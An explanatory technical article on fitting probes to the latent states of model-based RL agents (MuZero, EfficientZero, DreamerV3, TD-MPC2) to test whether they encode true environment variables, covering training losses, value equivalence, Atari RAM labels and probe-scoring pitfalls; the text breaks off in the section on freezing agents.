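# Probing the latent states of MuZero, EfficientZero and Dreamer for true environment variables

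## The agents, their latent states and what a probe measures

MuZero, EfficientZero and Dreamer are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. All three learn a world model, a set of neural networks that predicts what will follow from an action. Each agent compresses its observations into a long list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next list from the current one and an action. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so the height of a ball might be encoded in one of them, in a thousand jointly, or not at all.

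A probe is a small model fitted to predict one known quantity from an agent's latent state, such as the height of a ball, the angle of a pole, or the colour of the stone on a given point of a Go board. If the probe does well on held-out data, the latent state contains that quantity in a form the probe can extract. Probing is one of the more direct ways to find out whether an agent plans over something like the real environment or over an internal encoding that yields good moves without resembling it.

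*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes world models of this kind with a single scheme. An encoder maps an observation to a latent state, a transition advances that state, and optional heads predict quantities such as reward or value. The agents differ most in their training losses, the error terms that training minimizes, and it is hard to interpret a probe result without knowing those losses.

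### MuZero on one Atari frame and one Go move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built MuZero from three networks (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The encoder $h$, which they call the representation function, turns observations into a latent state. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (an estimate of the reward still to come).

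At each step of the Atari game Pong, the input to $h$ consists of the last 32 screen images, each 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, plus the 32 actions that led to them. Convolutional layers reduce this input from more than a million numbers to 9,216, arranged in a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. This grid is the encoded state $s_t$. To evaluate moving the paddle up, MuZero passes $s_t$ and the action "up" to $g$, which returns a predicted reward and a new grid of the same size.

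Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write the new grid as $s_{t+1}^{(1)}$. The subscript gives the time step the state represents, and the superscript counts the runs of $g$ since the last real observation. After $k$ runs, the result is the unrolled state $s_{t+k}^{(k)}$. In Atari, MuZero's tree search runs 50 simulations per decision, branching over different actions, then picks an action based on how often the search visited it.

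When the next real frame arrives, $h$ encodes it as $s_{t+1}$. There are now two latent states for the same instant: $s_{t+1}$, which $h$ computed from the screen, and $s_{t+1}^{(1)}$, which $g$ computed without it. Probing $s_{t+1}$ tests whether $h$ preserved the ball's position, while probing $s_{t+1}^{(1)}$ tests whether $g$ predicted that position correctly.

In Go, MuZero's input is the last eight board positions, and the latent grid keeps the shape of the board, 19 by 19 with 256 numbers at each point. A move enters $g$ as a plane of zeros with a single 1 where the stone goes. If the stone captures three others, a simulator would remove them from the board, but MuZero's search has no simulator and checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree. The unrolled state therefore contains only the information about the captured stones that $g$ has learned to put there.

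### What MuZero's training loss leaves out

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment and unrolls $g$ along the recorded actions for $K$ steps. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$ throughout. With the sums written out separately, as Guei and colleagues do, the loss is

$$L_\mu=\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p\big(\pi_{t+k},\,p_{t+k}^{(k)}\big)+\sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v\big(G_{t+k},\,v_{t+k}^{(k)}\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r\big(u_{t+k},\,r_{t+k}^{(k)}\big)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

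The symbols $p$, $v$ and $r$ stand for the predicted policy, value and reward after $k$ unrolled steps. Their targets are $\pi_{t+k}$, the policy produced by the search; $G_{t+k}$, the value target (both papers call it $z$); and $u_{t+k}$, the reward received from the environment. The last term penalizes large network weights $\theta$. In Atari, the value target is the sum of ten steps of real reward and the search's estimate of the rest. In board games, it is the final result, and the reward term is omitted.

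One Atari sample therefore contributes seventeen prediction errors: six for the policy, six for the value and five for the reward. A Go sample contributes twelve. None of these errors involves the screen or the board, so no term penalises a latent state from which the observation cannot be recovered. The encoded state $s_{t+3}$ does not appear in the sum either, so no term compares it with $s_{t+3}^{(3)}$, and the two have to agree only in what $f$ and $g$ compute from them.

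Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this. They describe the latent states as "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting values and policies. They aimed for value equivalence, which means the model must predict rewards and values correctly but need not preserve anything else.

The latent state may still encode the ball. Predicting points in Pong would be difficult without some trace of the ball's path, and 9,216 numbers leave ample room for information that the loss does not require. The loss does give reason to expect some variables more than others. A ball about to slip past the paddle changes the value a great deal, but the score display at the top of the screen has very little effect. In Go, most stones have some effect on who wins, so more of the board is likely to be encoded.

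*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the main successors to the 2019 MuZero: Sampled MuZero (2021), which searches over a sample of the actions when there are too many to enumerate, and Stochastic MuZero (2022), which adds chance outcomes to the transitions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the original team did not release an implementation, so outside researchers who probe "MuZero" are probing a reimplementation, usually a smaller one. Guei and colleagues used the open-source framework MiniZero, and LightZero (2023) is another.

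### EfficientZero's consistency loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, set out to get strong play from two hours of game time per Atari game. MuZero did poorly on that budget, and they put much of the blame on its thin training signal. A reward is one number and often zero, and value targets are noisy. The encoded state of the next real frame, by contrast, is a target with at least several hundred numbers in it. So they added a term that pulls each unrolled state towards the encoded state of what really happened:

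$$L_c=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\Big(\mathrm{sg}\big[P_1(s_{t+k})\big],\;P_2\big(P_1(s_{t+k}^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is largest when two vectors point the same way. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a fixed target during training, so the unrolled state moves towards the encoded one. It also helps prevent collapse, where the encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the two states match trivially.

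EfficientZero also changes two of the targets in MuZero's loss. It replaces the reward at each step with a running sum of rewards, because it is hard to predict the exact frame on which a point in Pong is scored. It also uses fewer steps of recorded reward in the value target as the recorded play gets older, and estimates the rest with a fresh search under the current policy. Of EfficientZero's changes, the consistency term mattered most. When Ye and colleagues removed it, the mean score over 26 Atari games fell from 1.94 times the human level to 0.88, and the median fell from 1.09 to 0.34.

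The term makes it more likely that a probe fitted on encoded states will also work on unrolled ones, but does not guarantee it. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors and compares them after $P_1$ has transformed them, so the raw latent states can still differ. The target also comes from the encoder, so if $h$ leaves the ball out of the latent state, the term does not penalize $g$ for leaving it out too.

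Newer versions have also superseded the 2021 EfficientZero. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions, and *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended it to many humanoid-control tasks at once under the name EfficientZero-Multitask. The newest version keeps the consistency loss and still has no reconstruction loss.

### TD-MPC2, a relative without a decoder

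Much of the careful measurement of positions and velocities comes from a different agent, TD-MPC2. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM on simple physical systems such as a pendulum, but did not test MuZero or EfficientZero. TD-MPC2 is the closest stand-in for those two because it also learns its latent state from rewards, values and its own future encodings.

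Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) designed *TD-MPC2* for continuous control, where an action is a set of motor commands. It has an encoder, a dynamics network, a reward head, a value head and a policy that suggests actions. At each unrolled step, its loss adds the squared distance between the unrolled state $s_{t+k}^{(k)}$ and the stop-gradient of the encoded state $s_{t+k}$, the reward error and the value error. A constant factor shrinks the weight of later steps. The model has no decoder to turn latent states back into observations. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control.

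The first of the three errors serves the same purpose as EfficientZero's consistency loss, but it compares the latent states directly rather than projections of them. Unrolled and encoded states should therefore lie closer together in TD-MPC2 than in a plain MuZero. TD-MPC2 also plans differently, by sampling whole sequences of actions, rolling each one forward in latent space, and shifting its sampling towards the sequences with the best predicted return.

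TD-MPC2 can take camera images or physical measurements as input. If the agent received a velocity as input, a probe that recovers it shows only that the encoder kept it. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) continues this line of agents, and *VIGOR* (2026) equips both TD-MPC2 (2023) and DreamerV3 with a method for coping with visual changes.

### Dreamer's two-part state

Dreamer's latent state, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM, has two parts. In DreamerV3, the version of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, they follow these rules:

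- deterministic part: $d_t=\mathrm{seq}(d_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$
- posterior: $z_t\sim q(z_t\mid d_t,o_t)$
- prior: $\hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid d_t)$

The deterministic part $d_t$ is a running memory that a recurrent network updates from the previous state and action. (The Dreamer papers write it as $h_t$, which is unrelated to MuZero's network $h$.) The stochastic part $z_t$ is a random draw from a set of categorical distributions. Dreamer draws it from the posterior when the current observation $o_t$ is available, and otherwise from the prior, which is predicted from memory alone. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes this as using the posterior during observation and the prior during imagination. The encoded state is the pair $(d_t,z_t)$, and an unrolled state is the result of running the recurrence for several steps on draws from the prior.

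A probe can take either part or both as input, and the choice changes what it measures. The memory $d_t$ depends on observations only up to time $t-1$, so a probe that finds the ball's current position in $d_t$ alone has found a one-step prediction, even though the agent observes every frame.

For probing, the most important difference between DreamerV3's loss and MuZero's is that DreamerV3 trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from $(d_t,z_t)$. The same prediction term also covers the reward and whether the episode continues. Two further terms bring the prior and posterior together. One trains the prior to match the posterior. The other, with a tenth of the weight, makes the posterior easier to predict, which puts some pressure on the encoder to drop details that cannot be predicted from the memory. Both terms switch off once the mismatch between the two distributions falls below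 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so small discrepancies between what Dreamer observes and what it predicts are not penalized.

Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals shape the state. On 14 tasks, they blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from reaching the representation, and found that performance depends mostly on reconstruction. Most of what a DreamerV3 state contains is probably there because it helps reconstruct the screen. Reconstruction favours large and static things. A ball a few pixels wide adds little to the reconstruction error, even when it matters a lot to the game.

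Dreamer uses a separate policy network to pick each action from the current state, without search. This network trains on imagined sequences of about fifteen steps.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3. Its tokenizer compresses video frames, and a transformer predicts future compressed frames. The tokenizer still learns by reconstruction, but Dreamer 4 has no RSSM, so findings about the RSSM's memory and prior do not automatically apply to it.

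### Agents that learn no model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. A typical one passes the screen through several layers of a network and outputs a score for each action. The intermediate layers are called hidden layers, and a researcher can probe the numbers they compute exactly as one probes $s_t$. The agent has no dynamics network, so it has no unrolled states to compare.

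The MuZero paper includes a closely matched model-free agent. For the game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network size and amount of training the same, but switched to a model-free loss (Q-learning), replaced the policy and value heads with a single head for action scores, and removed the search. This agent learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. They did not probe it, but a fair comparison needs a pair like this, because recovering a ball's position equally well from both networks is no sign of a learned model.

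### What a probe measures

A linear probe predicts the variable $y$ as a weighted sum of the latent numbers, $\hat y=w\cdot s+b$. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. For example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze each trained world model and fitted a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, for each physical quantity. They fitted on 80 per cent of the episodes and tested on the rest. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but not encoded linearly, and some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own computation, so such tests need controls.

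The usual score for a continuous variable is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values in the test data. Suppose that two probes read the height of a ball, in pixels, on four held-out frames:

| Frame | True height | Probe A | Squared error | Probe B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 40 | 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 50 | 900 |
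| 3 | 30 | 33 | 9 | 60 | 900 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 4 | 70 | 900 |

The mean height is 25, and the squared distances from it add up to 500. Probe A's squared errors add up to 18, so its $R^2$ is $1-18/500=0.964$. Probe B's add up to 3600, so its $R^2$ is $1-3600/500=-6.2$, far below the score of 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean.

Yet Probe B overestimates by exactly 30 pixels on every frame, so subtracting 30 would make its predictions perfect. A strongly negative $R^2$ can therefore occur when the latent state contains all the information but the probe is miscalibrated. This is a real possibility when a probe fitted on encoded states is applied to unrolled ones.

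The score also depends on how much the variable varies. If the true heights had been 24, 25, 25 and 26, Probe A's errors of one to three pixels would have given an $R^2$ of $-8$. When a variable has only a few fixed values, such as empty, black or white for a point on a Go board, the probe is a classifier and researchers report its accuracy instead of $R^2$.

### Probes and jointly trained decoders

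A decoder does what a probe does on a larger scale, since it recovers the whole observation. Ye and colleagues fitted a decoder to a trained EfficientZero after freezing all of the agent's parameters. Because training the decoder could not alter the latent states, the decoder was in effect a very large probe.

Guei and colleagues instead trained a decoder together with MuZero, minimising $L_\mu+\lambda_d L_d+\lambda_c L_c$, where $L_\mu$ is the ordinary MuZero loss and $L_d$ is the error between real and decoded observations, summed over the encoded state and all five unrolled steps. They set $\lambda_d$ to 1 in board games and 25 in Atari, and used the consistency loss $L_c$ only in Atari. The decoder's error also trains $h$ and $g$ to keep the observation recoverable from the latent state, which $L_\mu$ alone does not do.

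The agents trained with a decoder still played about as well as those trained without one. In 9x9 Go, the agent with a decoder had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1089, against 1000 for the agent without. With and without a decoder, the scores were 359 and 383 in Breakout, and 4,529 and 3,733 in Ms. Pacman. These results suggest that the decoder did not harm planning, but two agents can play equally well with different information in their latent states. If a stone's position can be decoded from one of these models after five unrolled steps, then a MuZero latent state can hold that information, but the latent state of a MuZero trained without a decoder may hold less.

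DreamerV3 raises the same difficulty because its decoder is part of the agent. If a probe recovers a position from its latent state, this confirms that training did roughly what the loss required. In TD-MPC2, the same result would be a by-product of predicting rewards, values and future latent states.

A decoder can be trained alongside an agent without affecting the agent's latent state. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) removed reconstruction from DreamerV3's objective and trained the state to predict values and past actions as well as rewards. They kept a decoder for inspection but placed it behind a stop-gradient, so its errors never reach the latent state. Its pictures therefore show what can be recovered from a state trained only on the other losses.

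## Choosing the variables and obtaining their true values

The true values a probe learns to predict must come from the environment, and how to get them differs between Atari games, physics simulators and board games.

### Reading Atari's memory

Researchers usually run Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. Its maintainer, the Farama Foundation, tells users that they cannot extract the x and y positions of sprites from ALE and refers them to an outside project. ALE does expose the console's 128 bytes of working memory at every time step. In games with a ball, the ball's coordinates are usually stored in two of those bytes, which differ from game to game.

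The outside project is the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), which Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built for 22 games. They looked up the bytes in commented disassemblies, which are reconstructions of a game's program with notes on what each part does. Their wrapper returns the named variables alongside every frame, in five categories:

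- the position of whatever the player controls
- the positions of small objects, such as balls and missiles
- the positions of other objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman
- scores, clocks, lives and other displays
- miscellaneous variables, such as the blocks in Breakout or the room number in Montezuma's Revenge

Only 27 of the roughly 300 variables concern small objects. Pong has six variables: the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. Breakout has 35, of which 31 are miscellaneous, mostly blocks. Blocks would therefore dominate a plain average over Breakout's variables, and the ball would have almost no effect on it.

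Anand and colleagues write that they verified the variables, but not how, so the important ones are worth checking. JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games, includes a script that shows the game next to all 128 bytes of RAM and highlights those that changed after each step. Moving the paddle in one direction should make one byte rise or fall steadily. Another quick check is to draw a cross at the labelled position on a few hundred frames. A linear probe absorbs a constant offset, such as a cross that is always three pixels to the left of the ball, but a cross that trails behind a moving ball suggests a timing error.

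Some games don't store an object's position in memory. According to a 2019 programmers' forum thread, *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, Combat puts its tanks at a known starting point and then issues only relative movements. For such a game, the researcher has to find the object on the screen.

### Physics simulators and board games

A physics simulator computes each image from an exact list of positions, angles and velocities, so a researcher can simply save that list with the frame. In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) instead took the centre of each object's outline in the camera image and converted it into workspace coordinates, because a real robot has no such list. Such labels contain measurement error, which lowers the best $R^2$ a probe can reach.

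Board games have exact labels. A program that knows the rules of Go can replay the recorded moves, account for captures and output the state of all 361 points. It can do the same for moves that MuZero only considered in its search, as long as they are legal. MuZero checks legality only at the root of the search tree, so some unrolled states follow from illegal moves. These states have no true board and must be left out. In Atari, one can similarly save the emulator's state, play the imagined actions in the emulator and read its memory.

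The choice of label matters even on a Go board. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, receives the stones labeled as "player to move" and "opponent" instead of black and white. An encoder with such input may keep the same distinction in its latent states. A linear probe for "black or white" can then fail, because the player to move alternates between black and white, while a probe for "own or opponent's" succeeds on the same states.

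### Labels that mislead

Atari agents usually act only on every fourth frame, a practice called frame skip. In Anand and colleagues' set-up, the emulator repeats each action for four frames, and the image is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of the last two. A moving ball can therefore appear twice in one image, while the emulator's memory holds only its latest position. Reading the memory before the step instead of after it is a worse error, because it makes every label four frames old.

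Suppose the ball moves two pixels per frame, so that a label one step (four frames) old is off by eight pixels. If the ball's horizontal position is spread evenly over the 160 columns of the screen, its variance is about 2,133, and a probe that reads the true position perfectly still gets $R^2=1-64/2133=0.97$ against the old labels. A score that high is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The mistake does distort the results for unrolled states, because a dynamics network that merely copied the ball's previous position would score better against these labels than one that moved the ball correctly.

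ALE's settings can cause similar trouble. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* state that, by default, ALE repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25, regardless of which action the agent chose. The dynamics network receives the chosen action, so part of its apparent error comes from the emulator's randomness. The researcher has to either switch this off or allow for it in the comparison. It also helps to record the software version, because the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list a correction in version 0.11.1 to how the new vectorized environment, which runs many games at once, ended its frame skips.

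**Angles.** A pendulum at 179 degrees and one at −179 degrees are two degrees apart, but the numbers differ by 358. A probe that cannot tell the two positions apart will minimize its squared error by predicting 0, which is the opposite direction. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle, then recovering the angle from them, avoids this problem. This is unnecessary in Cart Pole, where the episode ends once the pole leans about 12 degrees. It also does some harm there, because the cosine stays between 0.978 and 1, so even a tiny error in predicting it gives a very low $R^2$.

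A classifier can score well on a variable that barely varies by always predicting its most common value. If a missile is on the screen in 10 per cent of frames, always predicting "no missile" is right 90 per cent of the time. Anand and colleagues dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy measures how evenly a variable spreads over its values, and the missile's is 0.47 bits (0.33 in natural units), so it would be dropped. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) kept the same threshold for 20 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, and note that it removes some large objects from the labels.

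Whether a variable changes enough to be worth probing depends on the agent playing. If an agent never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the room number stays constant, and a weak Breakout player leaves most of the blocks unbroken. Probing two agents on their own games may therefore produce different lists of variables, or the same list with very different variances. Choosing the list from a common set of recorded games is safer.

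A probe can predict a variable that the latent state doesn't encode if the state encodes another variable correlated with it. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball. If their heights have a correlation of 0.9, a linear probe can predict the ball's height with an $R^2$ of $0.9^2=0.81$ from a latent state that encodes only the paddle's height. To avoid this, one can predict the ball's height from the paddle's and probe only for the remainder, or test on frames where the two are far apart. The score in Breakout has the same problem, because it follows from which blocks are gone.

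### Value equivalence

Which variables should be there in the first place? For MuZero, the most developed answer comes from the theory of value equivalence. It starts from the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ at how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, the environment returns the reward $r$ and the next state $S'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls the model value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi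 v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

The more policies and functions the two sets contain, the fewer models qualify. If they contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. If MuZero's objective covered all policies and functions, its latent state would have to contain every variable.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker condition that fits MuZero better, requiring only that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment, $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$. Many models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and planning in any of those models gives an optimal policy for the environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on the error in this condition.

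The useful result for probing concerns superfluous features. Suppose the state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value under every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Then a model can have any dynamics for $y$ and still be properly value equivalent.

### An object whose colour never matters

In an example game, a ball appears on the left or right, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent moves left or right and earns a reward of 1 if it catches the ball. Then a new ball appears. The discount factor is 0.9.

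Under the policy "always move left", the agent catches half the balls, so the average value $m$ satisfies $m=0.5+0.9m$, which gives $m=5$. A ball on the left is worth $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, and a ball on the right is worth $0+0.9\times5=4.5$. Neither the rewards nor the values depend on colour, so a MuZero encoder that maps red and blue balls to the same latent state can predict them as well as one that keeps the colours apart. If the encoder merged left and right, its best prediction for the reward of moving left would always be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

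A model that reconstructs the image does have a higher error if it merges the colours. Suppose the ball covers eight pixels, with red as $(1,0,0)$ and blue as $(0,0,1)$. Without the colour, the best guess is the purple halfway between, $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which gives a squared error of 0.5 per pixel, or 4 per image. Storing the colour reduces this error to zero.

The same game shows why the choice of functions matters. A model in which every future ball is red gets all the values above right, so it is properly value equivalent. But it does not meet the stricter definition, which includes all functions. For the function that is 1 for a red ball and 0 for a blue one, looking one step ahead contributes $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ in the real environment and 0.9 in the model.

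Whether colour affects the value depends on the policy. Under the policy "left for red, right for blue", a red ball on the left is worth 5.5 and a blue one 4.5. An untrained MuZero may treat the two colours differently by accident, and its early training targets will then depend on colour. This is one reason a latent state might contain an irrelevant variable. A simpler one is that convolutional layers pass on much of their input unless training removes it. Value equivalence therefore firmly predicts only that the latent state contains the ball's side, and is consistent with colour being present or absent.

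Trained agents also achieve value equivalence only partly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout and compared the rewards its model predicted for sequences of actions with the real ones. The errors grew as the evaluated policy diverged from the policy that had collected the training data. The latent state may therefore lack a variable that matters only in situations the agent never encounters, even though value equivalence requires it. This is a reason to probe first on frames from the agent's own play and to report results on unfamiliar frames separately.

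### A ball that covers one pixel in 4,200

A small ball contributes little to Dreamer's reconstruction error because it covers very little of the image. According to the Farama Foundation, an ALE frame measures 210 by 160 pixels, or 33,600 in total. A ball of two by four pixels, about the size of the one in Pong, covers 8 of them, or 0.024 per cent.

When the frame is shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a common input size for Dreamer, the same ball covers about one of the 4,096 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves out a white ball on a black background, the squared error summed over all pixels is about 1. An error of 1/64 in the brightness of every pixel, which is hard to see, adds up to the same amount. As long as the decoder can still improve the background by that much, doing so reduces the error as much as drawing the ball would.

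In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) use the term "object vanishing" for an autoencoder's failure to register small objects that the task depends on. They found it in the original Dreamer on five simulated robot tasks. When they replaced the decoder with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each latent state to its image, their agent did better on all five.

Ferraro and colleagues trained Dreamer on Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm has to touch a target, and varied the target's size. When the target was less than about five pixels across, the model represented its position poorly and the policy struggled to reach it. They also gave the target as coordinates, which make up a tiny part of the decoder's loss, and found that the agent could learn the task once they weighted those coordinates heavily enough. This is good evidence that the model represented small targets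 poorly because they made up too little of the loss. They measured the decoder's errors and did not fit a separate probe, but the policy, which uses the same latent state, also did poorly on small targets.

The pattern appears across Atari as well. Anand and colleagues fitted linear probes to several image encoders and scored them by F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The data came from random play:

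| Encoder's training | Small objects | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image (variational autoencoder) | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Predicting the next image's pixels | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive loss on image patches (ST-DIM) | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Even the encoder trained on the labels did much worse on small objects, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of seeing them and not from the loss, but the rest is still large.

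Losses without reconstruction can also miss variables. Boxing shows a clock on the screen, and a contrastive method called CPC can match one moment to a later one by the clock alone. Probes on CPC's representations scored 0.79 on the clock and between 0.04 and 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates, while probes on the pixel predictor's scored 0.27 on the clock and 0.42 to 0.54 on the coordinates. An average over all variables would hide which ones each method failed to capture.

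A small object may not be preserved in the latent state even if it strongly affects reward. For example, the ball is missing from the Breakout frames that Guei and colleagues decoded from MuZero.

### When predicting costs recovers the whole state

The colour example shows what a reward-trained model may lose. For one family of problems there is also a proof of what it must keep. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the hidden state $x$ and the observation $y$ follow

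$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{noise},\qquad y_t=Cx_t+\text{noise},$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, the noise is Gaussian, and each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, asked whether an algorithm that learns its latent state only by predicting costs can control such a system.

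Their algorithm drives the system with random inputs and records one long trajectory. At each step it sums the upcoming costs, excluding the part due to the inputs, over as many steps as the state has components. It then fits that sum as a quadratic function of the recent observations and inputs. Factoring the fitted matrix gives an encoder, a linear map from recent history to a latent state. The observations are used only as input, and the loss has no term for reconstructing them.

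Tian and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this latent state comes close to the best possible estimate of $x$ from the history, up to an invertible linear transformation. A linear probe could therefore read out every component of that estimate. The cost of the resulting controller exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the length of the trajectory. The main assumptions are these:

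- The system is stable, so that it settles down when left alone.
- The inputs can influence every component of the state.
- The observations over several steps reveal every component.
- The costs over several steps also depend on every component.
- Every input has a cost, and the observation noise affects every measurement.

The assumption about costs determines which variables the latent state has to represent. Let $p$ be the position of a cart and $q$ the thrust of its motor, with $p_{t+1}=0.9p_t+q_t$ and $q_{t+1}=0.9q_t+u_t$, and let the state cost be $p^2$. The current cost does not depend on $q$. Ignoring noise, the cost one step later is $(0.9p+q)^2$, which does, so a model that predicts the sum of the two costs has to represent the thrust as well as the position. A latent state includes velocity for the same reason. Now suppose there is also an indicator lamp that a second input can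 brighten or dim, and that affects neither $p$ nor $q$. The lamp is clearly visible to the camera, but it never enters the cost at any horizon, so the assumption fails and predicting costs does not require the algorithm to recover the lamp's brightness.

One version of the algorithm learns its dynamics as MuZero does, by predicting the costs that follow from unrolled states. This version has a problem that Tian and colleagues call coordinate misalignment. In their formulation, the predicted cost depends only on the length of the latent state, which rotation does not change. The encoded and unrolled states can therefore both be correct but use different coordinates. Tian and colleagues fit an extra matrix to align the two, and note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

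Atari is far from meeting these assumptions. Its dynamics are not linear, most steps give no reward, and MuZero collects data with its own policy instead of with random inputs that excite every part of the system. MuZero also trains deep networks by gradient descent, for which the theorem offers no guarantee. The theorem is still a reason to ask whether each variable affects the reward, now or later, directly or indirectly.

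### Sorting the variables before probing

A researcher can use that question to predict each probe's result before fitting it. Variables that determine the next reward, or the final result in Go, should be present in the latent state of any agent that plays well. Variables that only affect later rewards should be present too, though more weakly if the effect is distant or rare. If a visible variable affects neither rewards nor the final result, MuZero's loss gives no reason to expect a probe to recover it, while Dreamer's loss gives more reason the more of the screen the variable takes up.

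Combinations of variables are also worth including. In Reacher, for example, the reward depends on the distance between the fingertip and the target, and a model might represent that distance better than either position.

| Environment | Needed for reward | Needed for prediction | Visible but irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured-ball game | side of the ball | none | colour of the ball |
| Pong | ball near either edge, height of the nearer paddle | ball's direction, both paddles while the ball is far away | score digits, except near the end of a game |
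| Breakout | ball's position, blocks in its path | ball's direction, paddle's position | score digits |
| Go | ownership of each point at the end | stones on the board, points closed to immediate recapture | order of recent moves, apart from recaptures |
| Reacher | gap between fingertip and target | sine and cosine of the joint angles, joint velocities | background colour, if the researcher varies it |

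## Fitting the probe and ruling out false results

### Collecting the episodes

The policy used to record the episodes affects the probe's score. A random policy reaches situations that a good player avoids, such as a pole hanging straight down. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 random episodes of 100 steps for each of their physical systems. They drew the actions from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, noise that changes gradually, so successive pushes tend to point the same way. To cover more of the possible angles and speeds, they added bursts of strong actions and started the episodes from widely spread angles.

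Expert play is closer to the agent's late training data, but it covers fewer states. A good Cart Pole player keeps the pole nearly upright, which lowers $R^2$ by reducing the angle's variance. In strong Pong play, a probe can predict the ball's height from the position of the player's own paddle.

Anand and colleagues ran their Atari probes on random and expert play. The expert was PPO, a model-free agent trained for 50 million steps, with a fifth of its actions replaced by random ones for variety. In Breakout, the F1 score for their contrastive encoder, ST-DIM, was 0.88 on random play and 0.66 on expert play. Even the score for the encoder trained on the labels dropped from 0.94 to 0.87, probably because a good player breaks more blocks and produces more varied screens. The safest approach is to fit the probe on a mixture of policies and report test scores for each policy separately.

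### Freezing the agent and extracting its states

Freezing the agent means fixing its weights and switching the network to evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently during training. Batch normalization, for example, rescales its inputs using the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages during evaluation. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel (LeWM), a world model that learns by predicting its own next latent state, without rewards or reconstruction. In that reimplementation, stored averages that no longer matched the weights inflated the validation loss by a factor of up to 300.

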